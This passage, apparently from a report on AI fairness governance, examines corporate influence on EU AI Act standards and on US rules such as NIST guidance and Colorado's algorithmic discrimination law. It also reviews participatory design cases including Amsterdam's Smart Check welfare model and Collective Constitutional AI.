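Young and colleagues argue that this dependence shuts out criticism. Yet FAccT published their paper. It also published the study by Birhane and colleagues after NeurIPS, a larger machine-learning conference, had rejected an earlier version. Critics could answer that publishing a few such papers makes the conference look independent but changes nothing. That could be true, but it is hard to test if rejecting and accepting criticism both count as signs of company control. Young and colleagues also propose a public register of research funding, which would allow better tests. Researchers could use it to compare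 studies of similar products with and without company money, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

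## Companies in the writing of standards and laws

Companies also help write the rules that their products must meet. In the European Union, consultants and company employees together probably make up about half of the committee that turns the AI Act into technical standards. In the United States, business groups fought Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before it took effect. However, the European Commission rejected an international standard that large technology companies wanted to use to meet part of the AI Act.

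### How a legal duty becomes a technical rule

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and the courts. Developers of these systems must look for bias in training data, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap is too large. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission, the EU's executive, requests from a standards organisation. If a product follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching law.

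Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the EU's ombudsman.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | It asked for the standards in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025 |
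| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | They agree on a text by consensus |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | They collect comments on the draft and vote on it |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They approve or reject the final text |
| Assessment | Commission | Officials check the standard against the Act and the request |
| Publication | Commission | It cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins |

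National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the last step.

Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law, which is hard when the law is vague. Most developers of high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance. A company could therefore follow the standard, declare that its product complies and start selling it without an outsider first checking the results for bias.

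The standards are late, so CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces that drafts can skip the formal vote if they pass the public enquiry. The two organisations then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias, and critics object that a smaller group is now drafting them.

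The change matters most to outsiders, because the enquiry is their main chance to see a draft and object to it. If an equality organisation spots a serious flaw but the countries still vote yes, companies may be able to rely on the flawed text until the revision appears. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but doing so would delay rules it has been pressing CEN and CENELEC to finish.

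### The drafts on bias

The main draft standard on bias is prEN 18283. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, the standard will set requirements for assessing and treating bias from either data or the design of the algorithm. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

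This wording gives companies a say in what counts as bias. An employer who wants a system to prefer applicants without career breaks might not regard the effect on mothers as unwanted. The notice says the scope "includes" such bias, so the standard can cover other kinds. It must also serve an Act that aims to prevent unlawful discrimination. But the experts drafting the standard have to decide how much weight to give a company's own specification, and JTC 21 has given that job to its working group on engineering.

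A second draft covers dataset quality and governance, and a third, on risk management, covers risks to fundamental rights. JTC 21 has also worked on a technical specification for treating unwanted bias in some common kinds of prediction. *Standardised bias*, a commentary in the journal Internet Policy Review, points out that this specification is based on an existing international document and is not a full standard.

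Some standards have progressed faster than others. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the risk-management draft was ready in December 2025 and that experts were revising its scope in early 2026. The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was further ahead. Countries had 12 weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on it, as Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on standards, listed EN 18286 as finished and the bias draft as still under development.

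Standards usually prescribe a process rather than a result. For example, a standard might require an employer to calculate selection rates for men and women and record any gap, without forbidding an impact ratio below 0.8. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that focusing on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, warned there that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained.

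The Commission seems to want standards that do more than prescribe a process. It judges drafts against a checklist that includes reproducible tests, requirements that apply to the product instead of the company, and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Meeting these criteria would make a standard easier to enforce, but it would also require the committee to decide how much inequality is acceptable, which critics think a private body should not do. The committee's membership would then matter, because its members would be making a decision that a vague standard leaves to each company.

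### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal the names or employers of others at a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, made its own list, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people named in others' posts and a few from conference profiles. In early 2025 it published a count of 143 members.

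| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, which usually sent one person each, and nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which sent larger groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, as did Huawei, the only Chinese company on it.

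The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, companies and consultancies could account for anywhere from 39% of members, if none of the uncounted members belonged to either, to about 68%, if all of them did. There may also be a bias in who declares membership online, although the investigators saw no reason to suspect one. A consultant who advises clients on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee, because doing so can win business.

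In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of experts, and called this a natural feature of technical work. A year later it told the ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It based this claim on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, with results on an internal platform closed to the public.

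The two counts may not conflict. The Commission did not explain who the independents were, but if self-employed consultants chose that label, the survey counted as independent some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory had counted as corporate. Counting all 24 consultants on the group's list as independent would cut the corporate share to 38%. Whether companies have a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose.

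### How a company multiplies its voice

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, and a company can join the body in every country where it has a branch. Someone with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, who raised their hands at the same time and made very similar points. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw an expert representing one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country.

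A company can pay a consultant in a country where it has no office. Participants in meetings hear only a speaker's name and country, so the consultant can look like an independent national expert.

National bodies also hold the votes. In France, more than half of the national AI committee's members came from companies and 4% from civil society. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in the European organisations, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. An officer of one national committee said that about 20 people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards, so members whose employers pay them to attend have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

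Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so they cannot simply vote as their employer would like. But they can influence that position beforehand and decide how strongly to argue for it. Microsoft hosted a meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024, shortly before the AI Act was adopted, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns choosing a venue and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university.

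Trade unions, consumers, environmentalists and small businesses each have an official organisation that the EU funds to take part in writing standards. Together, the four receive about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not just those for AI. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote. At a CEN-CENELEC seminar (2026), the trade union confederation described its right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but of limited power, and said it did not have an expert for each of the 34 national bodies that vote.

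These groups do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Equinet, a network of public bodies that enforce equality law, also takes part. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. The Commission says that far more civil society members take part in this work than in other work on product safety.

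Most of the evidence about companies' tactics comes from interviews that an organisation campaigning against corporate lobbying held with just over ten people, several of them anonymous. The published national lists support its account of who is present. They don't show how often a company changed the wording of a rule on bias, and the drafts and minutes that might show this are confidential.

### The fight over an international standard

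The best-documented dispute over a standard's text concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert who worked on both the European and the international committees, large American companies pushed for it to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. They would then not have had to adapt to a separate European standard. Smaller European exporters would also benefit from common rules, but civil society groups have even less access to international committees than to JTC 21, the European committee.

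The problem was that the international standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh possible harm to people against its own opportunities. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men but saves the employer a lot of money. The savings could outweigh the harm under the standard's definition but are irrelevant under the Act's.

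The Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 went through it line by line, kept what fitted and wrote EN 18286 for the rest. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was part of the companies' aim, though there is no proof of that. The outcome shows that the Commission's oversight can stop a text that suits large companies, but here the text plainly conflicted with the Act. A lenient threshold for bias would be harder to reject, since the Act contains no number to compare it with.

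### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint against the Commission with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September with 13 questions. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produced and how they produced it. That was hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work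 in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have access to them.

The Commission replied in February 2026 and accepted that it had a central role. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. But the Commission held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The online platform its officials could use listed only the national body that had appointed each expert.

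It also argued against more openness. It said the Court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts, because they are not yet law. Releasing working documents, it argued, would hurt CEN and CENELEC, which make money by selling standards. It said that applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and so every company that develops AI.

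The last point is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because an engineer can name an employer and stay on the committee. The first point may be legally correct, but by the time a standard becomes law, the people who wrote it have already made the choices the public might want to question.

Anjinho was not satisfied with transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

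Anjinho found no maladministration in the decision of 25 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to increase the participation of civil society. Anjinho still made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent. The office announced the result two days later under the heading *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

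The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not failed in its duties. The finding does not cover whether JTC 21 is balanced, and the Ombudsman could not investigate CEN and CENELEC because they are private bodies. The suggestions are not binding, so the affiliations will stay secret unless the Commission or the standards bodies choose to release them.

### Common specifications

Yeung and Shaw have proposed that the Commission lead the work itself, through the AI Act's common specifications. These are technical rules that the Commission adopts as EU legislation, and they give the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. The Act allows them only as a fallback, for example if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

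A public authority would then decide how much bias is tolerable, and representatives of national governments would vote on its text. People could request the documents under the EU's access rules and challenge the final text in court. Companies could still give technical advice on a draft, but they would not help write it.

The main objection to having the Commission write the rules is that industry has much of the expertise, so the Commission might write rules that engineers cannot apply or that soon go out of date. Companies would also keep lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory itself complains that they weakened the AI Act while the EU's own institutions were writing it. But they would at least have to lobby an authority that answers to the European Parliament.

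The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to wait for JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The delay also helped those who wanted more time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, as part of a package to simplify its digital rules.

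In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The changes should speed up the development of standards and give smaller companies more of a role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Their participation would make it harder for a few large companies to dominate, but a small vendor of hiring software has much the same interest in a lenient rule on bias as a large one.

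### American guidance on fairness

In the United States, the main guidance comes from NIST, a government agency, and companies don't have to follow it. In 2022 NIST published a document that distinguished three kinds of bias in AI. Statistical bias comes from data and methods, human bias from the way people think, and systemic bias from the practices of institutions. NIST argued that technical work alone mostly deals with statistical bias.

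NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven features of a trustworthy system, including being fair, "with harmful bias managed". Under the framework, organisations should evaluate fairness and document the results, but it does not specify a fairness measure or set a threshold. A vendor could follow it using the four-fifths rule, equalized odds or its own measure. The framework also recommends that people with varied backgrounds inform decisions about risk.

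Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence this text. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, including many technology firms. NIST's process was more open than JTC 21's because it published drafts and comments, so anyone could compare what a company had asked for with what it got. Following the text was also voluntary, so companies had less to lose.

The next changes came from the White House. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The earlier instructions had encouraged them to find and fix discrimination based on sex, race, age or wealth. The new ones left out AI fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion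 from its AI Risk Management Framework. The order against "woke AI" came out the same day.

Such a revision would most directly affect the advice on diverse teams. The advice to evaluate harmful bias could survive because it is not necessarily about diversity policy, though a company might wonder which kind of bias the government now wants it to measure. This is political control of a standard more than corporate capture, where rules come to serve the interests of the companies they are meant to restrain. It also shows a weakness in the case for letting public authorities write standards, since a new government can change what counts as fair.

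### Colorado's law

Colorado gave NIST's voluntary framework some legal weight in May 2024, when it became the first American state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, SB 24-205. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal or government services. Developers of these systems and organisations using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, intentional or not.

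Developers had to tell their customers about a system's limits and known risks. Organisations using a system had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects every year, and tell people when it was used to help make decisions about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. A company that discovered and corrected a violation had a defence if it also followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.

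Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's artificial intelligence law with reservations. He worried that separate state laws would burden companies, and objected that the law regulated a system's results regardless of intent. Technology associations, investors and the state's chamber of commerce campaigned for changes. They argued that the law's "reasonable care" standard was too vague to plan for and that small firms could not afford the required assessments. Consumer groups, unions and civil liberties organisations defended the law, arguing that people rarely know when an algorithm has rejected them.

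A bill to revise the law failed in May 2025. Legislators tried again in a special session that August, but talks broke down over how to divide liability between the companies that build systems and those that use them. They agreed only to delay the law's start from February to June 2026. How liability is divided matters for fairness. If an employer is liable for a vendor's biased model but cannot inspect it, the employer cannot fix the problem, and the vendor has less reason to.

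Federal opposition grew. A presidential order of December 2025 named Colorado's law as an example of harmful state regulation and claimed that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the department joined the case. The department objected to the law's exemption for systems used to increase diversity, which it considered unequal treatment by race and sex.

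The claim about false results has some basis, because a company that adjusts predictions to equalise selection rates can make them less accurate if the groups differ in what it is trying to predict. But the law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal selection rates. A company could often have met that duty by using better data or dropping a requirement irrelevant to the job.

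In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law removes the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the compulsory risk programmes and yearly assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and offer a way to correct data and ask for human review. Ordinary discrimination law continues to apply.

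People keep most of the rights that they can use individually, but they lose the requirement that somebody look for patterns. A rejected applicant can find nothing wrong with an explanation because, as with COMPAS scores, bias against a group shows up only in data on many people. The yearly assessments would have prompted companies to examine such data.

Companies got much of what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to their lobbying, because the governor had doubts from the start and the legislature acted while facing a federal lawsuit. Some of the complaints about cost and vagueness were also reasonable. Because the original law never took effect, nobody can check whether the assessments would have been as expensive as companies feared or as useful as supporters hoped.

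### A catalogue of capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented at FAccT in 2026, Abeba Birhane and colleagues drew on earlier research and press reports to identify 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies can capture AI regulation. They then read 100 news articles and marked every description of one of these mechanisms, 249 in total.

The most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and avoidance of existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. Articles often linked the mechanisms to a justification, most frequently the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The campaign against Colorado's law used that argument, as have governments that want to attract AI companies.

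The list is useful because lobbying is only one way to influence a rule. Someone who counted only meetings with legislators would miss a company that edits an international standard, sends staff to seven national committees or persuades the public that bias is a purely technical matter.

Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how common capture is. They found 249 instances, about two and a half per article, but journalists report on influence when it is visible and controversial, and seldom write about rules that companies did not influence. Some mechanisms are legitimate in moderation. A company that tells a committee that a test cannot be run is lobbying, but it may be right. To show capture, a researcher would have to compare what companies asked for with what the rule required, and ask whether the change served anyone else. Researchers can make at least part of that comparison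 for NIST, which publishes comments, but not for JTC 21, whose drafts are confidential.

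## Giving affected people a say in design

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help decide how it works. Defendants, job applicants or welfare recipients, for example, could help choose what an algorithm predicts and what counts as fair. Most projects only ask for people's opinions, often just once, and the organisation in charge makes the decisions. Participants have influenced some systems, but they have rarely had the power to stop one unless they owned it.

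### From consultation to ownership

The approach grew out of Scandinavian projects of the 1960s and 1970s in which workers helped plan the technology they would use in their jobs. It has two main justifications. Affected people know things that designers don't, so a system may work better with their help. They may also have a right to a say in decisions about their lives, even if that doesn't improve the system.

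Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four degrees of participation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Degree | What participants do | Example: a lender's credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Borrowers answer a survey about which mistakes are worse |
| Include | Discuss options that the designers have drawn up | Borrowers debate three fairness measures the lender has picked |
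| Collaborate | Help create the options | Borrowers and engineers propose measures together |
| Own | Run the process and decide the outcome | Borrowers own the lender and decide whether to use a model at all |

A veto is hard to place on this scale. A council that can block an algorithm but not redesign it has less influence over the design than a collaborator does, though it has more protection against an algorithm it opposes.

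Delgado and colleagues applied the scale to 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects involved participants in designing the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example its inputs or the cut-off for a decision. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. No project let participants reject AI altogether, but such a project would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system.

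The interviewees blamed deadlines, funding and management targets. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought that was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that such limited participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits participants or replaces something more meaningful.

Many teams used stand-ins for affected people, such as teachers who spoke for children or actors who played patients. Stand-ins can badly misjudge the people they represent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which benefit recipients largely rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how willing recipients were to accept AI.

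### Dividing up donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from businesses and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff decided who got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping people connected with the charity design an algorithm that recommends recipients. The hardest question was how far volunteers should drive to reach poorer areas.

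The participants were charity staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations. All except the charity staff had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers paid $10 an hour, above Pennsylvania's minimum wage of $7.25. The people who ate the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the service worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

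Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that described two possible recipients and asked which should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last donation. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor. The resulting model could score any recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten thought the model built from their answers represented them better, and five preferred their own rules.

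The format of the questions influenced the answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on the pairs because she found it more realistic.

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m options, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. Nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose there are three possible recipients, A, B and C, and everyone within a group agrees:

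| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 143 | 46 |

B wins because no group ranks it last, even though A has more first-choice votes (46 to 43).

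The voting weights left the charity with much of its old power. Three staff members shared 46 votes, about 15 each, while the eight people from recipient organisations had three each. A staff member would also make the final choice from the algorithm's top 12 recommendations. Participants wanted both arrangements, mainly because staff knew the whole operation.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, up from 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

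The algorithm did better than the staff, at least in a simulation. But the researchers did not compare it with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, though it did not favour poorer areas. There is better evidence that the staff learned from the process. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that some gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. Openness did not always build trust. *WeBuildAI* reports that one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

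### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications the city should investigate. Officials wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

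The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but not gender, nationality or age. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, so officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. To measure fairness, they checked whether innocent applicants from different groups were equally likely to face investigation.

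In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. But the members doubted that the city should use such a model at all. In March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead with it. The members said it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

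The council's point about proportion has some merit. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent, it would flag 24 fraudulent ones and 97 others, so about four in five of the people flagged would not have committed fraud. But the city was looking for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so a larger share of its investigations would have found one.

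The first bias test, in May 2022, found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, even though it did not use nationality or gender. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, so keeping the old process would not have been neutral either.

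The city's data scientists then reweighted the past cases in the training data, a technique from academic research. In tests, the model was then equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But when the city tried it on live applications, some biases remained, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). One was against women, though the first version had been biased against men. The city found that the model was still neither fair nor effective, and abandoned it.

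Amsterdam was more careful than most. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told reporters it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam immediately disclosed everything when a reporter asked for its code and documents, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

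The council influenced the model's inputs but not the decision to build it. The city ended the project because of the pilot's results, more than a year after the council had asked it to stop. If the pilot had gone well, the council could not have prevented the city from using the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported it, because members were afraid of another scandal. That is a reasonable argument against a veto, since the city had predicted that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection. But the model's mistakes would also have harmed welfare applicants, and they had less to gain than the city, which expected to save €2.4 million a year.

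### Principles for a chatbot

Affected people are harder to identify when a product has millions of users. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write another. They chose the participants to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

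The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted them into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

consensus score = estimated share of group 1 that agrees × estimated share of group 2 that agrees

If 60% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. With groups of equal size, 60% of all participants agree in both cases, but the first statement scores higher because it divides the groups less.

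Requiring agreement between the groups prevents a large group from imposing its views on a smaller one, but it also makes it hard for a disadvantaged group to win protection that others oppose. For example, the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities failed because the groups did not agree on it.

The researchers rewrote the successful statements as principles and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own list. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of the Bias Benchmark for QA, which include age, disability and race, and did about as well in maths and language. The reason for the lower bias is unclear, because the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility but also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described what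 to avoid, and that difference in wording could have affected training.

Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public's, though it later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public therefore had some influence on a product that people used, but the company decided what to ask, how much agreement a statement needed and which result to adopt.

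### Speech recognition that Māori own

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. It had decades of recordings in the Māori language and wanted to transcribe them, but commercial speech recognition hardly worked for Māori. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which community groups read phrases aloud. About 2,500 people signed up, and they recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used these new recordings to train its own software, which by 2024 could transcribe Māori with about 92% accuracy.

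Te Hiku already had a way to make decisions on behalf of the tribes that own it, so it did not need a voting formula. It could have chosen not to build the software at all. It also controls the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means it looks after them for the community and allows only uses that benefit Māori. Te Hiku refused when Lionbridge, an American company that sold language data, offered to buy recordings.

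Ownership has limits. Te Hiku relied on free software from Mozilla and later Nvidia, and it cannot control recordings that others collect. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained partly on Māori speech from the internet, and Te Hiku's staff objected that Māori had not consented. The arrangement is also hard to copy because Māori already had shared institutions that could own a project, while people rejected by a hiring program usually don't know one another.

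### When people write their own tests

Affected people could also decide how to test a system that someone else owns. In earlier research, people chose from a list of fairness measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training design their own tests for a credit-rating model. Each participant first explained what fairness meant to them, then turned that idea into tests a computer could run, with help from a researcher and purpose-built software. The participants produced 47 tests.

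| Kind of test | Number |
|---|---|
| One existing fairness measure | 15 |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 |
| A rule about what information the model may use, or how much it may count | 18 |

Participants often wanted to protect people whom discrimination law does not mention. Only two of the 15 tests that used an existing measure concerned age or gender. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to be as likely as others with good credit to get a good rating, which a lender would not test if it checked only legally protected groups.

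The most popular tests were rules about what information a lender could use, such as a ban on using an applicant's gender or whether they had a telephone. People can reasonably object to a lender using such facts, whatever the effect on its decisions. But these rules are a poor way to detect unequal results. Smart Check left out gender and nationality and was still biased. Participants therefore need to see a system's results before they settle on a test. The study shows what people can design in about 95 minutes with expert help, but not whether a company would accept their tests, since no lender had promised to use them.

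Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a program that suggests candidates to recruiters at the Danish recruitment agency Jobindex. Of the 40 people they interviewed, 26 worked for the agency, as did Kaya, and five represented companies that were hiring. Only nine were job seekers, and seven of those were men.

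Most interviewees first said that fairness meant giving every qualified candidate the same chance. When the researchers asked how they would judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many began to compare groups instead. Kaya and Bogers concluded that these views best matched a version of demographic parity that compares only qualified candidates. For example, if five of 25 qualified candidates are women, a shortlist of five should include about one woman.

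That leaves open who counts as qualified. One of the agency's sales staff thought "cultural fit" was a qualification, which could let an employer reject people for being different. Three job seekers also wanted companies to explain why they reject people. No fairness measure covers this, and the request was lost when Kaya and Bogers turned the interviews into measures, so a company could do well on all of them without ever giving an applicant a reason.

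### Unpaid, token or powerless

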